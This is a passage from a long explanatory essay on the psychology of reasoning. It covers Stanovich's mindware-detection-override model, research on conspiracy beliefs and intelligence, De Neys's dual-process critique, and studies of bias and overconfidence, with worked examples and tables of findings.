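The memetic explanation is plausible but hard to test, because it is difficult to show that a belief does nothing for the person who holds it. In a survey of more than 2,000 people described by the British Psychological Society, those who believed in psychic powers tended to be more satisfied with their lives, and 70 percent of them said that their friends and family held similar views. The survey can't show that the belief made anyone happier, but agreeing with one's family is a benefit in itself, and that benefit, rather than memes, could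 explain why such a belief persists.

### How much intelligence protects people

The evidence on intelligence and unfounded belief is mixed. The science writer Michael Shermer calls it equivocal, though he also cites a 1974 study of high-school seniors in Georgia in which those with higher IQ scores were significantly less superstitious. Erceg, Galić and Bubić, in *"Dysrationalia" Among University Students*, found that rational thinking and self-control predicted belief in poorly supported claims among 159 students, but intelligence did not. A sample of that size could easily miss a weak relationship. Intelligence and rational thinking also overlap, so analyzing them together can hide part of intelligence's contribution.

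Tomas Ståhl and Jan-Willem van Prooijen may have found one reason for the inconsistency. They ran two online surveys, each of more than 300 people, on belief in conspiracies and the paranormal. People with high cognitive ability were just as likely as anyone else to hold these beliefs if they lacked the motivation to rely on logic and evidence (Medical Xpress, 2017). Ability seems to protect people mainly when they care about having good reasons. This fits Stanovich's distinction between the algorithmic and reflective minds, and evidence Stanovich and Toplak have gathered that links actively open-minded thinking to less superstition.

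Stanovich is pessimistic about correcting contaminated mindware through teaching. He told Kaufman that people who hold such beliefs have "too much mindware—not too little". A statistics course can supply a missing rule, but it won't necessarily remove an existing belief, and he expects it to help only a little. It is therefore important to identify contaminated beliefs correctly, and he has changed his mind about whether one large group of beliefs counts as contaminated.

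### From conspiracy beliefs to hidden causal forces

Stanovich's group originally counted conspiracy beliefs as contaminated mindware. The usual reason, given in *Analytic Thinking and Political Orientation in the Corona Crisis*, is that these beliefs generally lack supporting evidence and resist falsification. When Stanovich, West and Toplak designed the CART's conspiracy subtest, they assumed that the ideal amount of such belief was zero.

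Among 747 people who took the CART, those who believed more in conspiracies tended to be more superstitious, reason less well about probability and score lower on actively open-minded thinking. But the subtest measured belief in false conspiracies, and some conspiracies are real. Stanovich told Kaufman that researchers had filled their scales with the most preposterous examples and then drawn conclusions about conspiratorial thinking in general. *Are conspiracy beliefs a sign of flawed cognition?* (2024) supports this criticism with evidence that cognitive skills and thinking styles are related to belief in extremely implausible conspiracy theories but not to belief in plausible ones.

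In 2025, Stanovich and Toplak proposed that psychologists instead study a more general attitude, the belief that forces hidden from the public cause important events. UQAM's *Conspiratorial Thinking, Contested Beliefs and Actively Open-Minded Thinking* (2026), the abstract of a talk on this research, describes this as a move from contaminated mindware to "a cognitive style". Unlike contaminated mindware, which a person is always better off without, a cognitive style can be useful in some settings and harmful in others.

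In *Trust and Contested Beliefs*, Stanovich and Toplak reported how several attitudes correlated with belief in false and true conspiracies among about 680 people. They also calculated how well each person could tell the true conspiracies from the false ones. Correlations weaker than about 0.08 were not statistically significant.

| Measure | Belief in false conspiracies | Belief in true conspiracies | Telling true from false |
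|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in hidden causal forces | 0.768 | 0.485 | −0.310 |
| Anti-establishment attitudes | 0.478 | 0.493 | −0.035 |
| Paranormal beliefs | 0.558 | 0.223 | −0.338 |
| Credulity towards government | −0.123 | −0.352 | −0.178 |
| Actively open-minded thinking | −0.380 | 0.041 | 0.362 |

Suspicious people were more likely to believe in both true and false conspiracies. People who readily accepted government claims avoided some false conspiracies but missed more of the true ones. Neither suspicion nor trust is therefore reliable on its own, which is the main reason for no longer treating all conspiracy belief as an error.

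But people who believed strongly in hidden forces were noticeably worse than others at telling true conspiracies from false ones, while people with anti-establishment attitudes were about as good as others. The correlation of 0.768 may also be so high partly because the questions overlap, since someone who thinks that hidden groups control events in general will tend to agree that a hidden group controlled a particular event.

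Only actively open-minded thinking was associated with clearly better discrimination. The UQAM abstract also describes this thinking style as a significant predictor of belief in true conspiracies, but the correlation of 0.041 in this sample is too small to support that.

### Does "contaminated" presuppose a verdict?

Critics can object that psychologists who call a belief contaminated are just labelling an opinion they dislike. If researchers decide in advance which beliefs are irrational and build a scale from them, it proves little that people who hold those beliefs score badly on it. Stanovich now accepts this objection for conspiracy belief. He told Kaufman that the field had relied on the unrepresentative intuitions of ideologically biased investigators, and said the premature dismissal of the Covid-19 lab leak hypothesis showed how people use the phrase "conspiracy theory" as a weapon.

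One reply is that a verdict can come from the evidence. Employers who stop using handwriting analysis because it fails to predict job performance haven't presupposed anything. Following the philosopher Brian Keeley, Stanovich and Toplak apply similar reasoning to what they call mature conspiracy beliefs, claims that people have investigated for a long time without confirming. Suppose a real plot would have had a 90 percent chance of coming to light by now. The continued lack of confirmation then has a 10 percent chance of occurring if the plot is real and a nearly 100 percent chance if it isn't, so it reduces the odds that the plot is real about tenfold. The argument doesn't work for a new allegation, which nobody has had time to investigate.

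Researchers still have to judge the evidence well. In the same chapter, Stanovich and Toplak call the claim that most living white Americans are descended from slave owners a substantial exaggeration, on the grounds that queries to AI chatbots produced no evidence of a figure above 10 percent. They are probably right that the claim is exaggerated, but chatbot answers are a weak basis for scoring other people's beliefs as errors.

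We can also criticise how someone holds a belief without deciding whether the belief is true. A therapist might take memories of abuse as evidence that abuse occurred, and a lack of memories as evidence that the patient has repressed them. Suppose that 60 percent of abused patients report memories in therapy, compared with 20 percent of other patients. Memories then have a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.2, or 3, in favour of abuse, but the ratio for a lack of memories is 0.4/0.8, or one half, which counts against it. Whatever the numbers, the two outcomes can't both support the hypothesis, because their probabilities must add up to 1 whether it is true or false. The therapist is therefore making a mistake even if the patient was abused.

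Stanovich's list of features that prevent evaluation is neutral in the same way, but it also picks out beliefs that aren't harmful. Parents teach small children to stay away from the road by threatening punishment and refusing to argue, and what the children learn is true and may save their lives. The list is more useful for finding beliefs that need checking than for showing that a belief is false.

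How much a belief harms the person who holds it depends partly on how they act on it. A belief in lucky numbers does far more harm to someone who bets the rent on it than to someone who buys one lottery ticket a year. University of Toronto Magazine reports that Stanovich and his colleagues found that problem gamblers were more impulsive and more superstitious about luck than most people, though this doesn't show that superstition caused the gambling.

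## How detection, override and mindware combine to produce an error

In Stanovich's model, solving a problem like Linda's requires mindware, detection (noticing that the first answer may be wrong) and override. Psychologists have often left out one of the three. In 2002, for example, Kahneman and Shane Frederick suggested that abler people do better on such problems because they are more likely to know the relevant rules and to recognise when they apply. Stanovich replied in *Overcoming Miserly Processing* (2020), the Russian edition of a chapter from *The rationality quotient*, that someone can know the rule, see that it applies and still fail to override the tempting answer.

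### Why the three requirements depend on one another

Someone who has never learned the conjunction rule can't notice that her intuitive answer about Linda conflicts with it. If she did suppress that answer, she would have nothing to replace it with. We can therefore infer very little from her error about how alert or self-controlled she is.

As she learns the rule, it comes to mind more readily, so she notices the conflict more easily and finds it less tiring to hold back the first answer. Stanovich thinks knowing a rule well and noticing that an answer breaks it are closely linked, and may even be the same process. With enough practice, the rule becomes part of Type 1 processing and supplies the right answer automatically, so she has nothing to override.

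### The mindware continuum

Stanovich places people on a continuum according to how well they have learned the rule a particular problem requires. The same person can be at one end for a probability problem and at the other for a grammar problem. *Acquired Knowledge and Bias Susceptibility* (Burič, 2023) reproduces the 2018 version of the continuum, which has five stages.

| Knowledge of the rule | Noticing the conflict | Usual answer | What the answer reveals |
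|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | Impossible | Wrong | A mindware gap |
| Learned, but does not come to mind | Possible, but the person misses it | Wrong | A failure of detection |
| Learned, and comes to mind weakly | Probable | Wrong | A failed override |
| Learned well | Highly probable | Right | A successful override |
| Automatic | Very easy | Right | A correct first response |

A wrong answer can therefore have three causes and a right answer two, and a test score alone doesn't show which cause produced the answer. Speed doesn't show this either, since someone who applies a rule automatically can be both quick and right.

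The stages are also hard to separate. A half-learned rule is harder to use against a tempting answer, so a failed override can be partly due to incomplete knowledge. Stanovich's rule of thumb is that an error probably comes from a failed override if the person knows the relevant rule well, and is less likely to if they barely know it.

### Three people and the bat-and-ball problem

A bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much is the ball? The answer that comes to mind is 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. Write b for the price of the ball in dollars:

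b + (b + 1.00) = 1.10

2b = 0.10

b = 0.05

The ball costs 5 cents and the bat $1.05.

Suppose a nine-year-old, a nurse and a maths teacher try the problem. The nine-year-old can subtract, but she hasn't learned to work with two unknown prices or to check an answer against the question. She takes $1 from $1.10 and says 10 cents. Telling her to be careful probably wouldn't help, because she would just repeat the subtraction.

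The nurse learned all the necessary arithmetic at school, so she is somewhere in the middle of the continuum. If she says 10 cents without a second thought, she has failed to detect the conflict. If she feels that something is wrong and starts to work it out, but loses track of the two prices and falls back on 10 cents, her override has failed. If she adds up the prices, sees that they come to $1.20 and keeps going until she reaches 5 cents, her override has succeeded.

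The teacher has set dozens of problems like this. She sees at once that the 10 cents left after subtracting the dollar has to be split equally between the two items, and 5 cents is the first answer she thinks of. She may well answer as quickly as the nine-year-old.

Most adults resemble the nurse, so psychologists usually treat the problem as a test of miserly processing. Stanovich agrees that detection and override matter most here, but adds that comfort with numbers and a habit of checking sums also help. The Linda problem and Wason's card problem require more knowledge as well as more detection and override, so the cause of an error is harder to identify. A plain question about percentages has no tempting wrong answer, so people who get it wrong probably lack the knowledge to answer it.

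### Five kinds of error

Stanovich, West and Toplak use the model to sort errors in thinking into five categories. Three are kinds of miserly processing, and two are problems with mindware.

In the simplest kind of miserly processing, a person defaults to the autonomous mind, like the nurse who says 10 cents without a second thought. Many writers had called this an override failure. Stanovich keeps that term for people who have begun Type 2 processing and then given in to the intuitive response, and he includes much of what is usually called weakness of will. His example is the biologist Stephen Jay Gould, who knew the right answer to the Linda problem but described a voice in his head insisting that she couldn't just be a bank teller. Most people who get the problem wrong feel no such struggle, and Stanovich classifies their error as a default.

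The remaining kind of miserly processing is serial associative cognition with a focal bias, as in the puzzle about Jack, Anne and George.

A gambler who has never learned that the spins of a roulette wheel are independent has a mindware gap, while one who has picked up the belief that black is "due" after a run of reds has contaminated mindware. Stanovich admits that the line between the two problems is often unclear for beliefs about probability. Thinking harder can make things worse for the second gambler, who may override a sensible impulse to go home because he believes black is due.

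### First answers that are already right

Wim De Neys's memory-load experiment with the Linda problem seemed to show that correct answers need Type 2 processing, but he has since become the main critic of that view. In *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking* (2023), he argues against "exclusivity", the assumption that only deliberation can produce the correct answer on problems like these.

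Part of De Neys's evidence comes from people who get the problems wrong. Suppose people can win a prize by drawing a red marble from one of two trays. The small tray has 10 marbles, one of them red, and the large tray has 100, nine of them red. The small tray offers the better chance, 10 percent against 9 percent, but many people choose the large one because it has more red marbles. In a control version, the large tray has 11 red marbles, so the tempting choice is also correct. People who choose the large tray in both versions tend to be slower and less confident in the first, even when researchers limit how much they can deliberate. De Neys concludes that they have some sense of the ratio they are ignoring, though he acknowledges that a few studies have found no such effect.

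He also relies on two-response experiments, in which people answer each problem twice. Their initial answer has to be the first one that comes to mind. To prevent deliberation, researchers set a short deadline and occupy people's working memory. In *Adieu Bias*, a study of French speakers, participants saw a grid with four dots, had three seconds to answer a problem, and then had to pick out the grid they had seen. After that, they saw the problem again and could take as long as they liked.

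Bago and De Neys (2017) tested whether people reach correct answers by correcting a bad intuition. The British Psychological Society reports that such corrections were rather rare in their four experiments with hundreds of people. People who were right at the end had usually been right at the start. In *The Smart System 1* (2019), Bago and De Neys used seven further studies to make the same case for the bat-and-ball problem.

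The experiments are evidence about how successful reasoners reach the right answer, and they are compatible with most people's first intuitions being wrong. Suppose that 100 people each give a first, intuitive answer to a problem and then a final one. If 15 are right both times, 5 correct themselves and 80 are wrong both times, three quarters of the correct final answers were correct from the start, yet 85 percent of people had a wrong first intuition.

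Researchers also cannot be certain that they have prevented all deliberation. De Neys concedes this but replies that tighter deadlines and harder memory tasks usually leave the results unchanged. He also cites a large study by Lawson, Larrick and Soll, in which such restrictions reduced accuracy on a range of classic problems only from 62 to 52 percent. Deliberation apparently helped, but people gave many correct answers without much of it.

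Abler people may also do better partly because they have better intuitions. In *Do Smart People Have Better Intuitions?* (2018), Valerie Thompson and colleagues asked people to judge some problems by logic or statistics and others by what they believed. When the two conflicted, people of high cognitive capacity did better at judging by logic or statistics, and people of low capacity did better at judging by belief. The pattern was the same under a deadline. For the abler group, the statistics seem to have come to mind so readily that they interfered with judgments based on the stereotype. Raoelison, Thompson and De Neys (2020), in *The smart intuitor*, also concluded that capacity predicts good intuitions rather than good corrections.

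### How people know when to deliberate

De Neys also has an argument that doesn't depend on these experiments. If only deliberation can produce "5 cents", explaining how a person notices that "10 cents" conflicts with it leads to the regress that Woods and others raised about the reflective mind. De Neys argues that a quick, easy check can't solve the regress. If the check is enough to find the right answer, effortful deliberation is unnecessary, and if it isn't, the check can't reveal the conflict. People could avoid the problem by always deliberating, but they would waste effort and couldn't act quickly.

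His solution is that Type 1 processing can suggest both answers, each with a strength between 0 and 1. Write I₁ and I₂ for these strengths. The person's uncertainty is

U = 1 − |I₁ − I₂|

and she deliberates when U rises above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.6. For the nine-year-old, "10 cents" has a strength of 0.8 and "5 cents" has none, so U is 0.2 and she answers immediately. For the nurse, the strengths are 0.8 and 0.6, which makes U 0.8, and she stops to think. For the teacher, "10 cents" has a strength of 0.2 and "5 cents" 0.9. U is then 0.3, and she answers immediately too, but correctly. Deliberation changes the strengths, and it ends when U falls below the threshold again. It needn't lead to the right answer, since people may spend the time looking for reasons to keep their first one.

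The argument works against a strict form of exclusivity, but things other than a correct rival intuition could also make someone stop. An accountant who habitually adds up prices would find the $1.20 total without any intuition that the answer is 5 cents. De Neys's formula also allows doubt without a rival intuition, because a single weak intuition of 0.3 gives a U of 0.7.

Motivation is harder to accommodate in De Neys's model. Miroslav Sirota, in a commentary published with De Neys's article, points out that people sometimes give up on a problem while still uncertain because they no longer want to think about it. He suggests adding a component that adjusts the threshold according to how demanding deliberation is and how much the answer matters. That would bring the model closer to Stanovich's, in which a person's goals and thinking dispositions help determine whether she deliberates.

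### Stanovich's reply

In *A good architecture for fast and slow thinking*, Stanovich and Toplak (2023) welcomed De Neys's model and admitted that earlier work had exaggerated how often people override a first response. But they denied that anyone still made the mistake of assuming exclusivity. Psychologists had known since the 1970s that practice can make a deliberate procedure automatic, and Stanovich had applied the idea to reasoning in 2004 and 2009. Stanovich and Toplak complained that De Neys cited no theory published after 2000 that made this assumption.

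The continuum does have a place for correct intuitions, so the two-response results don't refute Stanovich's model. They do suggest that more of the people who reason correctly belong at the continuum's automatic end than his emphasis on override implies. But if researchers can attribute any quick correct answer to automatic mindware after the fact, no result could count against the model. They need to measure separately how well people know the rule, and then use that to predict how well they will do.

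### What the two accounts predict differently

Stanovich expects people to notice a conflict more easily as they learn a rule, and most easily once the rule is automatic. In De Neys's model, uncertainty is greatest partway through learning, when the two intuitions are about equally strong, and then declines as the correct one becomes dominant.

Burič tested Stanovich's prediction online with 196 people. Some of the problems were about base rates, such as this one: a person drawn at random from 995 dustmen and 5 lawyers is rich; is he more likely to be a dustman or a lawyer? (The chances would be even if being rich were 199 times as common among lawyers as among dustmen.) The others were invalid arguments with believable conclusions or valid arguments with unbelievable ones. To measure how automatic the rules were, Burič used similar problems with no tempting answer and counted how many of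 these problems people got right on a fast first response.

People with more automatic mindware did somewhat better on the tempting problems, with correlations of 0.19 for the arguments and 0.29 for the base rates. But they were hardly any better at noticing conflicts. Three of the four correlations with detection were 0.05 or less, and the fourth was 0.14. Burič concluded that the results gave Stanovich's model very little support. However, the study measured detection only on tempting problems that people got wrong. People with fully automatic mindware would have got few of them wrong, so the study can't show whether detection keeps rising or falls off at the automatic end of the continuum.

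If abler people succeed by sustaining an override, their advantage should be larger among slow answers. It should be larger still when researchers warn everyone about the tempting answer, because people then don't have to detect the problem themselves. Rachev, Peycheva and colleagues (2025) tested both predictions in *Does performance on the cognitive reflection test indicate cognitive miserliness?*, using the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of problems like the bat and ball. Their first study gave some support to the prediction about slow answers, but their second gave none, and neither supported the prediction about warnings. People with more working memory still did reliably better on the test. This counts against Stanovich's account of why ability helps and fits the idea that abler people often have better first answers.

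Researchers still disagree about how much correct reasoning is intuitive. *Exploring Logical Intuition in Base-Rate Problems Using the Instructional Manipulation Paradigm* reports results that support logical intuitions. By contrast, Bilancini, Boncinelli and Celadin (2024), in *Manipulating response times in the cognitive reflection test*, found that making people wait encouraged deliberation and time pressure hindered it. Practice may help people reach the right answer by either intuition or deliberation. When Raoelison and De Neys (2019), in *Extensive Repeated Practice Cues Intuitive Insight into the Bat-and-Ball Problem*, gave people 100 versions of the problem, those who learned to solve it were equally likely to do so by immediate insight or by careful thought.

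Meyer and Frederick (2023) ran 59 studies, mainly of the bat-and-ball problem, with 72,310 participants. Nick Byrd notes in a summary that they were not persuaded that most correct answers are intuitive. They also found that many people kept their wrong answer even when confronted with simple arithmetic that contradicted it. These people can't have failed merely because nothing prompted them to reconsider. Meyer told CUHK Business School that first conclusions can be "very sticky", even when people have put very little thought into them.

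## Which reasoning biases intelligence reduces and which it does not

If intelligence mainly helps people carry out an override, it should help a lot with some biases and hardly at all with others. The table shows how students' SAT scores correlated with their performance on reasoning tasks in two experiments that Stanovich and West published in 1998. The first experiment had about 180 students and the second about 530. A positive number means that students with higher SAT scores reasoned better.

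| Task | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a conclusion follows when belief points the other way | 0.470 | 0.410 |
| Wason's card problem | 0.394 | not used |
| Judging an argument apart from one's own opinion | 0.358 | 0.371 |
| Trusting a large survey over one vivid story | 0.347 | 0.376 |
| Reading a relationship from a table of counts | not used | 0.239 |
| Testing a hypothesis by changing one thing at a time | not used | 0.223 |
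| Ignoring how easily things might have gone differently | not used | 0.208 |
| Judging a decision apart from how it turned out | not used | 0.172 |
| All seven tasks in the second experiment combined | not used | 0.547 |

Belief bias, the first task in the table, had the strongest link with ability. Outcome bias, the tendency to think worse of a decision because it turned out badly, had the weakest, sharing about 3 percent of its variance with ability.

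Many of the links found ten years earlier were absent from *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability* (Stanovich and West, 2008), which reported seven studies in which many biases were uncorrelated with ability. The participants were students at a moderately selective American state university, who reported their own SAT scores. Students with higher scores were just as prone to framing effects (preferences that change with the wording of a choice), anchoring (estimates pulled towards an arbitrary number), outcome bias, base-rate neglect and the conjunction effect from the Linda problem. The same was true of the sunk-cost effect (carrying on with something because of what one has already spent on it), omission bias (preferring the harm from doing nothing to a smaller harm from acting) and myside bias. A review by Stanovich and colleagues (2013) came to the same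 conclusion about myside bias.

Some of this seems to contradict the earlier results. Outcome bias had at least a weak link with ability in 1998. When Stanovich and West gave 150 students the Linda problem in the 1990s, the 29 who got it right scored an average of 82 points higher on the SAT than the 121 who got it wrong. Differences in how the researchers presented the problems explain much of the apparent contradiction.

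### Seeing one version or both

Stanovich and West say that the classic biases are independent of intelligence specifically in between-subjects designs, where each person sees only one version of a problem and researchers compare the groups. In a within-subjects design, each person sees both versions and can compare them.

Tversky and Kahneman demonstrated a framing effect in an experiment published in 1981. Participants had to choose between two programmes to fight a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72 percent chose to save 200 for certain. Another group read that 400 people would die under the first programme, while the second offered a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all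 600 would. Only 22 percent of this group chose the first programme, although its outcome was the same in both versions.

Nobody in either group has made an identifiable mistake, because it is reasonable to prefer either the certain outcome or the gamble, and each person saw only one wording. The bias appears only in the 50-percentage-point gap between the groups. To find out whether ability matters, researchers have to compare this gap among abler and less able people. Suppose 70 percent of the abler students choose the certain option under the first wording and 20 percent under the second, while the figures for the less able students are 74 and 24 percent. The gap is 50 points for both, so ability has made no difference to the framing effect.

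Now suppose that every student answers both versions, a few pages apart. A student who chooses to save the 200 but then gambles when she reads about 400 deaths has contradicted herself. She may notice this if she remembers the first version and sees that 400 deaths out of 600 leave 200 survivors. More intelligent people tend to remember and compare well. In 2003, Robyn LeBoeuf and Eldar Shafir found a similar pattern for a thinking disposition, the enjoyment of effortful thought. People who enjoy it were as susceptible to framing as others when they saw one version, but they were more consistent when they saw both.

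Outside the laboratory, people usually see only one version of a problem. A surgeon might tell a patient that 90 percent of people survive an operation without adding that 10 percent die. Between-subjects results are therefore better evidence of how much intelligence protects people in ordinary life, while within-subjects results are better evidence of what people can do once they have a reason to check.

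Between-subjects tests of ability are also imprecise. Suppose a study divides 400 students into a higher-ability and a lower-ability group of equal size, and 100 students from each group read each version of the disease problem. If the true percentages are 72 and 22 for both groups, chance alone could make the gap between versions differ between the groups by up to about 17 points. A single study of this size could therefore miss a moderate benefit of ability. Stanovich and West have stronger evidence than this because they found the same result for many different biases, but it doesn't rule out some effect of ability on individual biases.

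### When ability helps

In another experiment in the same article, Stanovich and West found four biases that abler students did avoid more often. They included belief bias, the tendency to pick the cards that the rule mentions in Wason's problem, and denominator neglect, as when people choose a tray with 9 red marbles in 100 over a tray with 1 in 10.

The fourth was probability matching. Suppose that 70 percent of the cards in a pack are red and 30 percent are blue, and a player wins a dollar for each colour she guesses correctly, with the dealer reshuffling after every card. Many people guess red about 70 percent of the time and blue about 30 percent. They can expect to be right on

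0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58

or 58 percent of the cards. Someone who guesses red every time will be right on 70 percent.

To explain why intelligence reduces some biases but not others, Stanovich and West use the same three requirements as in their account of errors: mindware, detection and override. Ability can't make up for a missing rule, and it doesn't help a person who has the rule if nothing prompts her to use it. Someone who reads only one version of the disease problem has no such prompt. Nearly everyone agrees that wording shouldn't change a choice between life and death, but nothing suggests to the reader that the wording is having an effect. If people can notice the conflict between the rule and a tempting answer, and the problem takes little effort to get right, most will get it right whatever their ability. Ability should matter most when people know the rule, have some reason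 to think they need it, and must keep a tempting answer out of mind while they apply it.

Belief bias fits this description well. An example is the argument that all mammals walk, that whales are mammals, and that whales therefore walk. The conclusion is false, but it follows from the premises. Experimenters tell people to assume that the premises are true and to judge only whether the conclusion follows, so people don't have to detect for themselves that they need to set their beliefs aside. They still have to imagine a world where whales walk and keep it separate from the real one long enough to check the argument. This is cognitive decoupling, and the belief bias task has the highest correlations in the table.

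Other evidence suggests that knowledge, ability and disposition are all needed together. Among 216 undergraduates who solved probability problems, being good with numbers helped only those who had both relatively high general ability and relatively reflective thinking dispositions, since knowing a rule is of little use to students who are unlikely to apply it.

The role of sustained effort is less certain. On marble problems like the one with two trays, people who take longer tend to be more accurate, as the theory predicts. On probability matching, people who answer quickly tend to do better, which suggests that they already know what to do. In the experiments by Thompson and colleagues, abler people still did better under a strict deadline on problems where logic or statistics conflicted with belief, so better first answers may partly explain even their success with the whale argument.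 The framework explains the pattern of results well, but researchers can usually explain a missing correlation by pointing to one of the three requirements.

West, Toplak and Stanovich tested how these skills relate to one another in a larger study of 793 students, also published in 2008. Students who avoided the classic biases tended to be better at judging arguments with unbelievable conclusions, even after the researchers controlled for cognitive ability. The two skills therefore share something that SAT scores don't measure. Thinking dispositions are the obvious candidate. Questionnaires on open-minded thinking and enjoyment of thought predicted both skills slightly better than SAT scores did alone. This shows that ability doesn't fully explain the skills, but the improvement is smaller than one might expect from a theory in which the reflective mind plays such a large role.

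### Whether the experimenters have the right answer

All of this assumes that the experimenters know which answers are correct. Since the 1980s, some philosophers and psychologists have argued that they often don't. Gigerenzer holds that under some accounts of probability the rules don't apply to a single case such as Linda, so a person who breaks them in judging her has made no error. Kahneman joked in 1981 that people who defend the majority's answers in this way recognise only two kinds of error, "pardonable errors by subjects and unpardonable ones by psychologists". Stanovich calls them Panglossians, after the character in Voltaire who thinks all is for the best.

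In a 2000 article, Stanovich and West tried to settle some of these disputes by looking at who gives which answer. Scores on the various tasks correlated with one another at about 0.25 to 0.40. This counts against the suggestion that wrong answers are momentary slips, because slips are random, and a student who slips on one task should be no more likely to slip on another. The results also count against the suggestion that the problems are too hard for human minds. Ability did correlate with performance, but on each problem, some students with SAT scores below the sample average gave the right answer, so most of the students had the ability to solve them.

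To address the dispute over norms, they borrowed an idea from the psychologist Paul Slovic and Tversky, that the better people understand a correct rule, the more willing they should be to accept it. In 1974, Slovic and Tversky had applied this idea to a principle of decision theory, that if two options lead to the same result in some circumstance, that circumstance should not affect the choice between them. They showed people an argument for the principle and one against it. People found the argument against it at least as convincing and mostly kept their original choices, so the results did not support the principle.

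Stanovich and West reasoned that more able people are more likely to have understood a problem, so the answer they favour is evidence of which norm applies. By this reasoning, the 82-point difference in the Linda problem supports the conjunction rule. But sometimes more able people don't favour the textbook answer. In another experiment, students chose what information they would need to judge how likely a hypothesis was. Students who asked how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were false, the denominator of the likelihood ratio, scored higher on ability tests and reasoned better on other tasks. Those who asked for the base rate did not, even though Bayes' theorem requires both.

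That last result shows that the method was applied honestly, but it also shows a weakness, because the base rate is relevant whether or not abler students ask for it. Abler students may also agree with experimenters for reasons other than understanding, such as having taken more statistics courses or being better at working out what an examiner wants. The method is also in some tension with the rest of Stanovich's theory, since he denies that intelligence makes people rational yet uses it as evidence of what rationality requires. He can reply that if abler people merely tend to favor an answer, that is still a clue that the answer is rational. But where ability and performance are unrelated, as on most of the list from 2008, he has no such clue and must argue on other grounds for what counts as rational.

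Those grounds are fairly strong for framing. The norm lets people choose either programme and requires only that they choose the same one when the options are the same. Critics must therefore argue that the options differ. The psychologist David Mandel has argued this, pointing out that many people hear "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which makes the certain option better than saving exactly 200.

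### Students, SAT scores and single questions

Other critics accept the norms but doubt that the correlations are as low as reported. The students in the 2008 studies had SAT scores averaging about 0.6 standard deviations above the national mean, and their scores were only 55 to 70 percent as spread out as those of test-takers nationally. Stanovich and West acknowledged this limitation. In a discussion of lukeprog's 2011 LessWrong post, *Table of cognitive tasks that do and do not show correlations*, one reader quoted these figures and said he strongly suspected that the correlations would be much higher in a sample from the whole population.

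Statisticians have a standard correction for this. Write r for the correlation among the students and u for the national spread divided by the students' spread. The estimated correlation in the full range is

r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

With the figures above, u is between 1.43 and 1.82. An observed correlation of 0.20 becomes 0.28 to 0.35, and one of 0.40 becomes 0.53 to 0.62, but one of 0.05 becomes only 0.07 to 0.09, and zero remains zero. So the reader was right about tasks such as belief bias, where the true correlation with ability is probably well above the published one. However, the correction assumes that the relationship is the same across the whole range of ability. If framing effects were much stronger among people of low ability, a sample of university students would not show it.

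Using self-reported SAT scores is a smaller problem. They correlate with official scores at about 0.8. Random misreporting of that size would lower a true correlation of 0.25 to 0.20, which is far too small a drop to explain why some biases show no correlation with SAT scores.

The answer to a single problem depends a good deal on luck, mood and how the person happened to read it, and this noise weakens any correlation. In the second of the 1998 experiments, no single task correlated with SAT scores at more than 0.41, but the seven tasks together correlated at 0.547, because the noise partly cancels out when researchers add the scores. The combined score shares about 30 percent of its variance with SAT scores, well above the 4 to 12 percent that Stanovich's usual figures imply.

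Burgoyne and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, gave 331 people several tests of rationality and several of intelligence. They used statistical models to estimate what the tests of each kind had in common, leaving out the noise in individual tests. The two estimates correlated at 0.54. Attention control, the ability to stay focused despite distraction, partly accounted for the link between rationality and fluid intelligence, which fits the idea that more intelligent people are better at holding back a tempting answer. Only some of the rationality tests had enough in common to combine in this way, so the correlation doesn't apply to every bias.

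Studies of more varied groups also found that intelligence reduces some biases but not others. In 2007, Wändi Bruine de Bruin and colleagues gave seven tests of decision-making to 360 adults from a wide range of backgrounds. People of higher ability did better overall and resisted framing better when they saw both versions of a problem. But *Cashing out cognitive biases as behavior*, a LessWrong post that compares this study with an earlier one by Andrew Parker and Baruch Fischhoff, notes that both found almost no correlation between IQ and resisting the sunk cost bias. People who resisted it were also barely more likely than others to avoid the other biases. Resisting it may instead depend on having learned to ignore sunk costs. In a later experiment, people worked to earn a lottery ticket and could then swap it for a strictly better one, yet 23 percent kept the worse ticket. Crystallised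 intelligence predicted who would keep it, but fluid intelligence did not.

None of these studies directly tests the main claim from 2008. To correlate a bias with ability, researchers normally need a bias score for each person, and a framing effect that appears only as a gap between two groups doesn't provide one. Even very large studies tend to use problems that reveal the conflict. *Comparing fast thinking and slow thinking* (Lawson, Larrick and Soll, 2020) studied 1,706 people, but its version of the Linda problem displayed all the options together. Anchoring is easier to study because researchers can show each person a different number and compare it with that person's estimate. In 2010, Oscar Bergman and colleagues asked people to consider an arbitrary price for various goods and then say how much they would pay. Contrary to what Stanovich and West had found, the arbitrary price had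 less influence on people of higher ability, though it still influenced them.

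## Overconfidence and the belief that bias is other people's problem

A wrong answer is an unwarranted certainty only if the person is too sure of it. Psychologists measure overconfidence by asking people how confident they are in each answer and comparing that with how often they are right.

A person is well calibrated if she is right about as often as her confidence implies. Of all the answers she is 80 percent sure of, about 80 percent should be correct. The usual overconfidence score compares the averages:

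overconfidence = mean confidence − proportion correct

Suppose a woman answers ten true-or-false questions, giving 50 percent when she is guessing and 100 percent when she is certain.

| Her confidence | Questions | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 | 2 |
| 90% | 2 | 1 |
| 70% | 2 | 1 |
| 60% | 3 | 2 |

Her mean confidence is (3 × 100 + 2 × 90 + 2 × 70 + 3 × 60) / 10, or 80 percent. She got 60 percent right, so her overconfidence score is 20 points.

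A score of zero can hide bad errors. If she had got eight right but been wrong on two of the three answers she was certain of, her score would still be zero. Ten questions are also too few to judge anyone by. A person who knows 80 percent of such answers will get six or fewer right about one time in eight.

The Behavioural Insights Team, a British organisation that applies behavioural research to policy, asked a representative sample of 2,024 UK adults 30 true-or-false questions. Their average confidence was 83 percent, but they got only 68 percent right. Around one person in five was well calibrated, and overconfident people outnumbered underconfident ones by almost five to one. Even when people said they were 100 percent sure, they were wrong 15 percent of the time.

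### Ability and overconfidence

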